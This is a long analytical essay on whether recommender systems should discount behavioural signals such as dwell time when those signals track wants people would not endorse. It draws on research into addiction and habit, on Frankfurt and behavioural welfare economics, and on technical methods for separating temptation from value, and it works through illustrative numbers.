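The most direct test of incentive-sensitization theory is *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026). Participants repeatedly chose whether to make an effort to earn time on an app. The researchers measured "wanting" as a person's general willingness to make the effort, after accounting for the difficulty and the time offered, and asked separately about enjoyment.

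In the first experiment, 95 young adults were about as willing to make an effort to use TikTok as to use Netflix, but they enjoyed TikTok less. The gap between "wanting" and liking was therefore wider for TikTok, but this was because liking was lower, whereas the theory predicts higher "wanting".

The second experiment compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. The groups showed no clear difference in "wanting", and the first group enjoyed TikTok more. When the researchers removed TikTok's colour and sound, enjoyment fell sharply but "wanting" hardly changed, and people who felt addicted responded no less to the change than the others. Scores on the Bergen scale were unrelated to any of these measures.

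Gunschera and colleagues conclude that problematic use of social media probably works differently from drug addiction. Their results count against the popular idea that TikTok has sensitized its users in general, but they are weaker evidence about the few who are worst affected. If Anderson and Wood are right, most people who say they feel addicted are not, so the second experiment may have included few real cases. The task didn't test sudden reactions to cues such as notifications, where Robinson and Berridge would expect to find "wanting". The measure may also not be very sensitive, since it barely changed when the app became much less enjoyable.

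For most heavy users, habit is a better description than addiction. A small minority probably has a condition that needs treatment, whether or not it works like a drug addiction.

### Why habit and addiction need different discounts

When habit drives an act, the act provides almost no evidence of what the person wants now. Suppose someone opens an app in 90% of the idle moments when they want to see it, and also in 90% of those when they don't. Opening it is then no evidence of whether they want to see it, and a system should give it no weight.

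With addiction, lingering on something can be evidence that a person does not endorse watching it. Suppose that people who are glad to see gambling videos linger on 50% of them, while people trying to quit gambling linger on 80% (these numbers are again invented). If a user is initially equally likely to be in either group, one long pause should lower a system's estimate that the user is glad to see such videos from 50% to 38%. Ignoring the pause would leave the estimate too high, and giving it a small positive weight would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

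A platform could test for a habit by removing the cue, such as a notification. If the person stops opening the app and doesn't miss it, habit was probably the main reason they opened it. If they come looking for it, they may value it. But a person with an addiction would come looking too, so this test can make a craving look like a firm preference. Their actions in calmer moments, such as blocking gambling sites or asking for help, are then better evidence of what they want. Even so, not every act by someone with an addiction is a mistake, and Bernheim and Rangel allow that people sometimes use drugs because they prefer to.

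The two errors also cause different harms. A system that misclassifies a habit as an addiction may take away something harmless, and telling the person they are addicted could weaken their sense of control. The reverse error may lead the system to keep supplying the cues that trigger the addiction.

Asking people how much they are enjoying something would help to show when they want it more than they like it. They would need to answer at the time, because people are poor at recalling how they felt, as Williams and Rhodes (2023) warn in *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*. But the drinkers in the ten-year study still liked alcohol as their disorder developed, and someone who enjoys every drink can still want to stop.

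## What it means to endorse a want on reflection

Someone who enjoys every drink but hopes to stop wants to drink and wishes they didn't want to. Reflective endorsement means approving of one's own want after calm, informed consideration. Philosophers and economists disagree about how to define this approval, and some doubt that there is always a fact about whether a person endorses a want.

### Frankfurt's addicts

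The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such conflicts in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire to feel the craving, but lacks what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

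He then describes three addicts. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to abstain, but takes the drug anyway. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. The "wanton" addict has never considered which desire he should act on.

Suppose all three are addicted to gambling, and a feed shows each of them a video of a roulette player on a winning streak. All three may immediately stop scrolling, follow the wheel with their eyes and watch to the end, because the video can trigger an equally strong craving in each of them, whatever they think of it. Brown uses a similar example to illustrate the economist Amartya Sen's argument that actions alone don't reveal a person's preferences. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

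The two gamblers' records can differ. The unwilling gambler might hesitate before opening the app or close the video early, though people do both for many other reasons. Their behavior outside the session differs more clearly. The unwilling gambler may block betting sites, while the willing one, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get the desire back if it lost its force. But nobody will see the willing gambler do this as long as the craving is strong.

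*Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) defends Frankfurt's view that only the willing addict is morally responsible for taking the drug. Neither the willing nor the unwilling addict controls the act, but only the willing addict's act expresses who they are. A recommender needs the same distinction, even though it doesn't have to blame anyone, and the distinction is hard to draw. Chandra Sripada proposes that people are responsible for what they do out of care for something. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One’s Deep Self*, objects that this would make people who are struggling to recover responsible for their relapses. For example, a gambler might return to the betting shop because he cares about his friends there, even though he doesn't endorse the betting.

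### Three standards of endorsement

The simplest standard is **approval now**. A want passes if the person, asked today, is glad to have it and to act on it. Its advantage is that approval is an actual state of mind, so a system can ask about it. But people can approve or disapprove because they are misinformed, in a bad mood or embarrassed.

**Informed approval** is meant to remove these faults. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, but he is dehydrated and clear fluids would be better for him. If he fully understood his condition, he would want his actual self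 to want clear fluids.

Railton's wording avoids a problem that Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, raises for simpler versions. Someone who already knew everything might have no desire to read, but we can't infer from this whether an ignorant person should read. Railton's informed self advises someone who is still ignorant, and could well recommend reading. However, nobody can consult this informed self. Thoma suggests that any such standard should reason from a person's current interests without replacing the most basic ones, or the standard will no longer be the person's own.

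The third standard, **error-free choice**, relies on choices instead of attitudes. In their earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel assumed that a person has a single set of preferences. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2009, manage without that assumption. They describe each choice by the options available and by its "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or the order of a list, which can affect what people choose but which an outside adviser would not count as part of the options. They then define a relation P*:

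x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose someone can go to sleep, watch a comedy or watch videos of car crashes. At noon, they choose sleep over the comedy for that night, but at eleven that night they choose the comedy. They never choose the crash videos if either alternative is available. Sleep and the comedy are then both better for them than the crash videos, but the method doesn't rank sleep against the comedy.

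Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, for example by overlooking some of them or misjudging the consequences. If the person had misread the clock at eleven and thought it was nine, the analyst could discard that choice and rank sleep above the comedy. Bernheim and Rangel's own example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car.

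This standard treats present bias differently from most of the economics of self-control. A person who knows the time and watches the comedy anyway isn't mistaken about the options. Some economists would trust the choice made at noon because temptation did not affect it, while others would trust the choice made at eleven because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle this. Asking the person to pick which choice should count doesn't help, because they would have to pick in advance, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made in advance.

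Three cases show how far the standards differ. The first is the unwilling gambler. The second is someone who watches a dating show most evenings, enjoys it, and says they wish they had better taste. The third is the man from an earlier example who stops at every knitting video but is ashamed of his interest.

| | Approval now | Informed approval | Error-free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling gambler | Discount | Discount | Discount, if cues distort the choice |
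| Guilty pleasure | Discount | Keep, if the show costs little | Keep, or no verdict |
| Ashamed of a harmless want | Discount | Keep | Often no verdict |

Under all three standards, the gambler's lingering should count for less, though under error-free choice this depends on a particular theory of addiction. Bernheim and Rangel regard cue-triggered drug use as a mistake, so they discard choices made near drug cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. If gambling works the same way, the gambler's decision to block betting sites should count for more than an evening spent watching roulette. If the gambler's judgment is sound both times, the two choices conflict and error-free choice gives no reason to discount either.

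The viewer of the dating show currently disapproves of wanting to watch it, but may stop feeling guilty on realising that it is relaxing and takes up an hour they would otherwise waste. If the hour comes out of their sleep, the want may fail the test of informed approval. They know exactly what the show is like, so the test of error-free choice doesn't discard any of their choices as mistakes. The want passes that test if they choose the show in advance as well as on the night, but the test is inconclusive if they keep planning to watch something else and then choose the show on the night.

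The approval-now test gives the wrong answer about knitting because the man is ashamed of it. Informed approval does better, since he would probably stop being ashamed if he looked clearly at the belief behind his shame. Error-free choice gives conflicting results, because he chooses knitting when alone and rejects it in company. Shame is not a misunderstanding of the options, so both choices count unless he is mistaken about something, such as how his friends would react.

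### The argument for discounting

Whichever standard one adopts, the case for discounting a behavioural signal has the same form:

1. What serves a person depends on what they would endorse.
2. Some signals track wants that the person would not endorse.
3. So those signals deserve less weight when a system is trying to serve that person.

Thoma lists three reasons someone might accept the first premise: that a good life consists in getting what one endorses, that people are the best judges of what is good for them, and that others should respect a person's judgment even when it is wrong. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters will reject the premise and see no reason to discount time spent on a dating show that the viewer enjoys. But the argument requires only that endorsement matter enough that a system should not ignore it, even if other things matter too.

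There is good evidence for the second premise. Most participants in the phone experiment set limits on their own use, and most American smokers have said they want to quit. However, the premise is only that such signals exist, and we would still need to work out which of a given person's signals they are. Brown goes further and claims that nobody can infer second-order preferences from behavioural data. That seems too strong, because blocking a betting site is behaviour and decent evidence of a second-order desire.

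The conclusion applies only to systems meant to serve people. A company that only wants to predict how long someone will watch has no reason to discount dwell time. Discounting also changes a ranking only if it lowers some signals relative to others. If a feed ranks posts by dwell time alone, halving the weight of dwell time everywhere leaves the order unchanged. If the feed also uses likes, the same change gives likes more influence, and people can press "like" impulsively too. Discounting therefore helps only if it falls mainly on signals that people would disown, or if the signals that replace them are better.

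### Is there a rational self to consult?

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises the way many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. It argues that this approach pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The approach uses psychology only to explain the errors, and leaves unexplained how the inner agent came to have consistent preferences.

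They imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published knowledge. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. But there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment, and if his reasons don't settle the matter, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the more prominent item, as Joe does. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference to uncover.

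One reply, *The econ within or the econ above*, argues that economists can do without an inner agent by treating rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes instead of as a process of reasoning. Thoma concedes much of the criticism. If hidden preferences are actual states of mind, it is implausible that everyone has a complete and consistent set. If they are only what a person would prefer under ideal conditions, they may not reflect what the person cares about now.

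But Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's method survives, because it corrects clear mistakes and leaves other conflicts unresolved. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth may avoid a sweet, meat-free mince pie because she thinks it contains meat. One can disregard that choice without assuming that she has a hidden ranking of every dessert. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) answered Sugden's criticisms, and Sugden (2021) repeated the charge that most work in the field assumes that people have an inner rational agent.

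The objection is weaker against Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who actually wishes to quit and can say so. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a two-system model may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. The objection is much stronger against the claim that a system can tell which of two pleasant videos someone "really" prefers. Many choices on a feed probably resemble Joe's, so position on the screen can determine them without overriding any preference.

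Sugden prefers to judge policies by the opportunities they provide. On this view, people do better whenever they keep all their old options and gain some new ones. For a feed, this would favour giving users more settings over guessing what they would endorse. The approach is less helpful to people who want fewer options, such as the phone users who were willing to pay to keep their time limits.

### Whose opinion reflection expresses

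People can reflect calmly and still repeat what others think. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. If asked in her first year at the firm, she might have sincerely endorsed her wish to practise law. A survey about a feed has the same weakness. People may approve of the news and disown the dating show because they have learned which answer sounds better.

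Second-order desires can also conflict with one another. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will*, imagines a person who wishes to be more conservative and also wishes to be more radical. Frankfurt writes that such a conflict, if severe enough, "destroys him as a person". Levine finds this strong and prefers to treat freedom as a matter of degree, depending on how well a person's desires at different levels fit together. A system could treat endorsement of a want as a matter of degree too.

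One reply to the worry about social pressure is to examine disapproval as critically as the want itself. Brandt's test applies to the knitter's shame as well as to his interest in knitting, and the shame would probably do worse. The reply has limits, because a thoroughly self-deceived person may give the same answer at every stage.

What people endorse on reflection can also depend on when they are asked. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998), who let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snacks were to be delivered at the same time of day. So choosing well before a reward arrives doesn't guarantee a calm decision. People surveyed at midnight may be more tolerant of late-night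 scrolling than people surveyed at noon.

What people say they want can depend on how they are asked. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and others, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, so neither figure has a better claim to be the true one. Similarly, people might answer "Should we remove these videos?" differently from "Would you choose to add these videos?"

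Sometimes a question even leads someone to form a new want. In Brown's story, the lawyer may feel no frustration with her career until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Her wish to paint is still hers, but nobody could have found it beforehand because it began in that conversation.

A sensible response is to ask on different occasions and in different ways, and to act only on answers that mostly agree. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's caution to attitudes. The unwilling gambler would probably give the same answer at noon and at midnight, but the viewer of the dating show might not, in which case a system would have little reason to interfere.

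### Paternalism and the cooking researcher

When a parent limits a toddler's chocolate for the child's own good, the parent overrides a real desire. Infante and colleagues use this example to show that economists like to call choices mistakes because an adviser who corrects mistakes sounds less like a parent. Engineers who discount signals such as dwell time may be doing the same thing, deciding which wants are respectable and describing the result as what users would endorse.

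One reply to the charge of paternalism is that no feed is neutral. Every ranking gives dwell time some weight, even if that weight is zero, and each choice of weight favours some of a user's wants over others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make a similar argument about cafeterias, which have to arrange the food somehow. Another reply is that discounting dwell time is meant to apply the user's own standard. It is hardly paternalistic to show fewer betting videos to a gambler who has asked for fewer.

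These replies work less well when a system infers the standard and acts on it without telling the user. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Infante and colleagues discuss, object to policies that exploit people's psychological quirks, even for their own benefit, because this reduces people's control over their own decisions in a way that persuading them with reasons does not. By this reasoning, a platform should tell users what it is discounting and why, and let them refuse.

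*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. Its system, Dawn, takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days. Language models describe what the person did, combine these observations to guess at the person's motives, and use the guesses to propose tasks for an AI agent. The aim is to identify what people need, not just what they do.

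One participant learned that Dawn had identified a harmful tension between his research and the time he spent cooking with friends. He wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" On reflection, he agreed that the two activities competed but rejected the conclusion that this was bad for him. Dawn had described his behaviour correctly but added a value judgment that the behaviour could not support, because only he could say whether cooking was worth the time it took from his research.

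Such a judgment can be hard to notice because the rest of the description is accurate. In a separate test, nine participants rated the accuracy of Dawn's inferences at 1.30 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. A system that stuck more closely to facts scored 1.72, but the difference was not statistically significant. A short period of observation can also mislead. Another participant, whom Dawn had watched only during spring break, thought that several of its inferences described who she was that week rather than in general.

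Looking beyond the immediate task still seemed to help. Twelve people rated how well proposed actions addressed their underlying needs, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's proposals averaged 4.60, compared with 3.84 for proposals based only on the task. The two kinds of proposal were equally useful in the short term. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system needs some sense of direction to do more than reinforce existing behaviour, but that users should have a say in that direction. The cooking researcher could reject the judgment because he saw it, but he might never have known about it if a feed had silently removed recipes on the same grounds.

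### Recommenders and self-understanding

Brown uses Frankfurt's ideas to ask whether recommenders help or hinder people in being themselves. On this account, authenticity requires at least "volitional alignment", which means acting on desires that one endorses, and self-understanding, which includes knowing what one would endorse.

Brown argues that recommenders damage volitional alignment by design, because they learn mainly from signals that correlate poorly with second-order desires. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar give the example of a person who falls for headlines about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now, but would rather not be someone who does. Each click brings more such headlines. The argument rests mostly on examples and doesn't establish how often feeds frustrate their users in this way. Brown also notes that real platforms include measures of quality in their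 rankings, so the problem is a matter of degree.

The same signals can improve self-understanding, as they did for the journalist whose recommendations led her to realise that she was bisexual. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about oneself this way. If a wristband judged from someone's tone of voice that they were angry, and they believed it without reflection, Doyle argues that they would be letting statistics about other people decide what they feel. Brown replies that this objection applies only to people who defer to the algorithm, and that comparing oneself with similar people is otherwise reasonable. Someone deciding whether to have children, for example, might ask how parents with similar lives have found it.

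This makes discounting harder to defend. If a music service relied only on what people said they wanted to hear, the journalist might never have found the "sapphic" playlist. Brown accepts that giving users more control could reduce such discoveries, and suggests that a platform could describe the pattern it has found and ask whether the user wants more of the same. The platform could then give lingering little weight in the ranking but still use it as a reason to ask.

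The question would have to make clear whether "users like you" are people who watch the same things or people who live nearby. It would also have to reach the right person, because on a shared tablet it could reveal someone's interest to the whole family before that person had recognised it.

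## Methods for discounting signals a person would not endorse

Even a platform that asks users what they want has to decide how much weight to give a pause until they answer, and most users never will. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to set that weight. Behaviour alone provably can't show which of a person's acts are mistakes, so each method needs information or assumptions beyond behaviour.

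### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function is how much the person values each thing they could do. The planner turns those values into actions, and it includes the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who sees only the actions can't work back to a single reward function, even after learning exactly what the person would do in every situation.

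Suppose someone always opens a crash video when the alternative is a friend's holiday photos. At least three combinations of values and planner fit:

| Value of the crash video | Value of the photos | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks whatever they value more |
| −1 | 0 | Picks whatever they value less |
| 0 | 0 | Opens crash videos whatever they value |

The people in the first two rows have opposite values, but the second always makes the choice that is worst by their own values. Both therefore behave identically, and no experiment on their behaviour could tell them apart. The general proof relies on the third row. For any behaviour, one can imagine a planner that produces it regardless of the person's values, so the behaviour can't rule out any set of values.

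Scientists usually dismiss far-fetched explanations like the second row with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both parts of the person. They find that Occam's razor doesn't help, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program, so the reverse of a person's true values is about as simple as the true values.

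All three rows are also among the simplest possible explanations, because they need little more than a list of what the person does. A realistic account would be longer, because it would have to specify which cues mislead this person, by how much, and whether tiredness makes it worse. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer but don't prove it, and their result doesn't hold for contrived programming languages in which a complicated explanation happens to have a very short name.

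They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house and would lose only if Bob held the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and her call is consistent with two opposite aims. She may want to win the money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

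In practice, an observer would watch Alice play other hands, especially ones where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this works only because observers already hold many normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone. People share many of them, which is why they often agree about who has made a mistake.

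Ratings and survey answers are also behavior, so inferring a person's values from them requires an assumption about how they relate to those values. Every method for discounting a signal therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, and that assumption largely determines which signals the method discounts.

### Modelling the error

If researchers know what kind of mistake people make, they can build it into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts.

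With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so the person plans to wait the extra day next month. The formula for present bias used earlier treats all later rewards alike, whereas this discount grows quickly at first and then levels off.

Evans and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Each place brings one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a donut is worth 8 on arrival and −6 a step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 0 on arrival and 10 a step later. The café is five steps away, and the route passes a donut shop after three. (These numbers are invented, again with k = 1.)

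| Where the person is | Donut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8/4 − 6/5 = 0.8 | 10/7 = 1.4 |
| At the door of the donut shop | 8 − 6/2 = 5 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

A person sets out for a café and ends up with a donut. Someone who foresaw this might take a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

To infer preferences, the program works backwards from the observed route. It considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, how strongly they discount future rewards, whether they foresee their own lapses, what they believe about opening hours and how erratically they choose. It calculates how likely each would have been to take that route, and gives more weight to those who fit it best. The route matters more than the destination, because someone who simply wanted a donut could have gone straight to a nearer branch.

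In one test, a person made three trips, two ending at a donut shop and one at a café after a detour around the donuts. A program that did not account for present bias concluded that the person preferred donuts and had to treat the detour as random. The full program, which did, put the probability that they preferred the café at 59%. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Both figures are close to even, so the result shows that choosing donuts on two of three trips need not be evidence of preferring them, but it is only weak evidence that the person prefers the café.

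The method assumes that people's mistakes take the forms in the model, and that what they really value is the total reward without any discounting. The second assumption favors the planner's preferences, and no record of people's routes could justify that choice. Comparing the program with human judges tests whether the program and the judges share assumptions, not whether those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

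In their other experiments, the judges' explanations depended on context. One group of 120 people had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation for a trip that ended with a donut. Other participants, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, gave mistaken beliefs (such as not knowing about a nearer branch) and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. A feed seldom provides evidence as informative as the first half of a walk, although a recipe search followed by forty minutes of crash videos comes close.

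The method has trouble with addiction. The simulated people can be wrong about opening hours, but they know exactly how rewarding each meal will be, so none of them can want something without liking it. If the program were applied to someone who gambles out of craving, it would have to infer that gambling brings intense immediate pleasure. If the later losses were large enough, it might still conclude that the person would be better off stopping, but it would be wrong about why they continue.

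### Calibrating behaviour against a trusted signal

Another method is to choose one signal to trust, without specifying the cause of the error. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, call this signal an anchor. In Twitter's data on notifications that recommend a tweet, they used the "See less often" button as the anchor. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value, and used it to interpret all the other behaviours.

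A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose people value half of their notifications, never press the button on those, and press it on 1% of all notifications. They must then press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value. Now suppose they press it on only 0.4% of the notifications they linger over. If lingering doesn't change how readily people press the button on an unwanted notification, a fifth of these notifications are unwanted, because 0.4 is a fifth of 2. People value the other 80%, compared with 50% of all notifications, so lingering is evidence that they value a notification.

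The real calculation used a diagram of which behaviours depend on which and three days of interactions from millions of users. It also needed a rough guess at how much people valued their notifications, so Milli and colleagues assumed that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by the algorithm were valuable.

The results depended heavily on whether the diagram included a link between opening a notification and pressing "See less often". People were more likely to press it after opening a notification, probably because they needed to see the tweet before judging it. One version of the diagram left this link out, and the final version included it. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification after each behaviour.

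| Behaviour | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the notification | 44% | 69% |
| Watching a video | 25% | 77% |
| Lingering for more than 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |
| Lingering for more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The starting estimate was 50%, so without the link, a long pause counted against a notification. With the link, a long pause was slightly better evidence of value than a reply. The method was meant to correct the faults of engagement signals, but it gave dwell time more weight than many critics of dwell time would.

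Milli and colleagues chose the final version of their diagram partly because it matched their expectation that any engagement, apart from opting out, should be a good sign. The link makes sense, since people have to look before they judge. But because that expectation influenced the choice of diagram, the study can't be evidence that lingering shows value. They suggest comparing the estimates with users' survey answers, which platforms have also used in live trials of ranking.

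The method assumes that the anchor means the same thing whatever behavior preceded it. Milli and colleagues decided against using Twitter's "favorite" button as an anchor because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. The meaning of "See less often" can vary too. The man who is ashamed of his interest in knitting presses such a button on videos he would enjoy, and the method would infer that he does not want them.

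Compulsion causes the opposite error. Suppose people press the button only 1% of the time, instead of 2%, when they compulsively linger over an unwanted notification. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications they linger over, 40% of these are unwanted, but the method would still estimate 20%. Someone with an eating disorder who watches every dieting video to the end and never thinks of pressing the button would appear to value the videos.

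### Learning from what brings people back

In the model of session length by Kleinberg and colleagues, users who foresee a bad session stay away altogether. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, assume a more gradual response. Each session makes a person somewhat more likely to return, both through a momentary pull that fades quickly and through a lasting value that fades slowly. The expected number of visits per day is

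base rate + sum over past sessions of [ a₁ · b₁ · exp(−b₁ · t) + a₂ · b₂ · exp(−b₂ · t) ]

where t is the number of days since the session. The number of extra visits that a session triggers through momentary pull is a₁ on average, and b₁ is how fast the pull fades. The numbers a₂ and b₂ do the same for lasting value, and b₂ is smaller than b₁.

Suppose b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 0.1, and compare an evening of clickbait with an evening of skiing lessons (the numbers are invented).

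| | Clickbait | Skiing lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits from momentary pull, a₁ | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Extra visits from lasting value, a₂ | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Extra visits per day, six hours later | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Extra visits per day, five days later | 0.003 | 0.024 |

The evening of clickbait and the evening of lessons each trigger a total of 0.45 extra visits, so a platform that only counted visits would rate them equally. But the clickbait has about five times the effect of the lessons after six hours, and about an eighth of their effect after five days. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a platform with enough data on the timing of visits can separate the two components for each user. It can then recommend whatever has the most lasting value.

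Their tests used only synthetic data, generated from their own model. Recommendations based on the estimated lasting value served the simulated users much better than recommendations based on engagement, but this doesn't show that real people return for these reasons.

The method assumes that momentary pull fades faster than value. It only separates effects that fade quickly from those that fade slowly, so labelling them "momentary pull" and "value" depends entirely on this assumption. A video that shows someone how to fix a boiler may be very valuable and give them no reason to come back, so the method would underrate it.

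The method fails if a compulsion to return fades slowly, and there is good reason to think it can. Habits shaped people's use for weeks in the phone experiment, and sensitization in addiction can last for years. The method would count such a lasting compulsion as value and recommend more of whatever caused it. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which a person's visits may no longer depend on how good their experience was.

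Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, offer a model that could help with habit. In their model, a person's visits have momentum:

next rate of visits = current rate · (1 − f + g · z)

Here f is the rate at which visits would decline on their own, g is the positive effect of the latest recommendation, and z is the person's interest, which lies between 0 and 1. Heavy use reduces interest, and time restores it.

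Suppose f is 0.2 and interest is full. Someone who opens an app ten times a day and gets poor recommendations, with g = 0.1, drops to nine visits a day. Someone who opens it once a day and gets good recommendations, with g = 0.3, rises to 1.1. The first person still visits about eight times as often as the second, mainly because they visited more often to begin with. A change in how often people return is therefore better evidence about recent recommendations than the number of visits is.

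It isn't conclusive, however. If the second person's interest fell to 0.5, their visits would drop to 0.95 a day although the recommendations were just as good. Saig and Rosenfeld use the model to time breaks, which reduce visits at first but let interest recover. A well-timed break can increase visits in the long run. Their method aims to increase visits, so its success wouldn't show that people endorse them. And if someone with a compulsion returns regardless of what the feed contains, even the changes are weak evidence.

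### Comparing choices with ratings

Return visits are one signal that has to reveal two things. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use two signals instead. In their model, each item has an enrichment, u, which is the value the user genuinely wants from it, and a temptation, v, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but in different proportions:

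choice score = c · u + (1 − c) · v

rating score = f · u + (1 − f) · v

Anwar and colleagues assume that f is larger than c, meaning that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. They argue that rating usually involves more reflection.

Suppose c is 0.3 and f is 0.8, and that a cat video has a choice score of 6.9 and a rating score of 3.4. Then

0.3u + 0.7v = 6.9

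0.8u + 0.2v = 3.4

Multiplying the first equation by 0.2 and the second by 0.7 gives them the same v term. Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.5u = 1, so the enrichment is 2 and the temptation is 9. Judged by the choice score alone, the video would have looked excellent.

The calculation is sensitive to errors. In general,

u = [ (1 − c) · rating score − (1 − f) · choice score ] / (f − c)

These weights multiply any error in the rating score by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. If people rated almost as impulsively as they chose, with f at only 0.4, the multiplier would be 0.7/0.1 = 7, and a rating half a point too high would raise the estimated enrichment by 3.5 points. The method works well only if people are much more reflective when they rate than when they choose.

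A wrong guess at the weights also distorts the enrichment estimate. If f is really 0.4, the same video gets a rating score of 6.2. A system that assumes f is 0.8 will then estimate the video's enrichment at 5.9 instead of 2, and treat a tempting video as reasonably worthwhile.

The scores also illustrate the impossibility result. Suppose the video has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2, and the weight on enrichment is 0.7 in choices and 0.2 in ratings. The choice score is again 6.9 and the rating score 3.4, but this person would be choosing wisely and rating on impulse. Only the assumption that f is larger than c rules out this person, but users often press dislike without deliberating.

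### Why the most enriching item can be the wrong one

Even with these estimates, a platform can fail if it recommends whatever has the most enrichment. Anwar and colleagues explain why with a story about one of their own DVD rentals. The first disc was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and the renter returned it unwatched after four months. The renter finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

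The value of a recommendation to people depends on their alternatives. The options below are based on examples from the paper, but the scores are invented, and c is again 0.3.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 9 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Popular science programme | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Gambling on another site | 1 | 8 | 5.9 |
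| Revising for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.8 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending only the lecture fails, because they leave to gamble and get a value of 1. If the platform recommends the science programme, they stay and get 6. But adding the cat video to the list makes them worse off, because they choose it and get 2. If the user would otherwise revise for an exam, recommending the science programme harms them, because they watch it and get 6 instead of the 9 they would get from revising. In that case the platform should recommend the lecture, because they will ignore it and go and revise.

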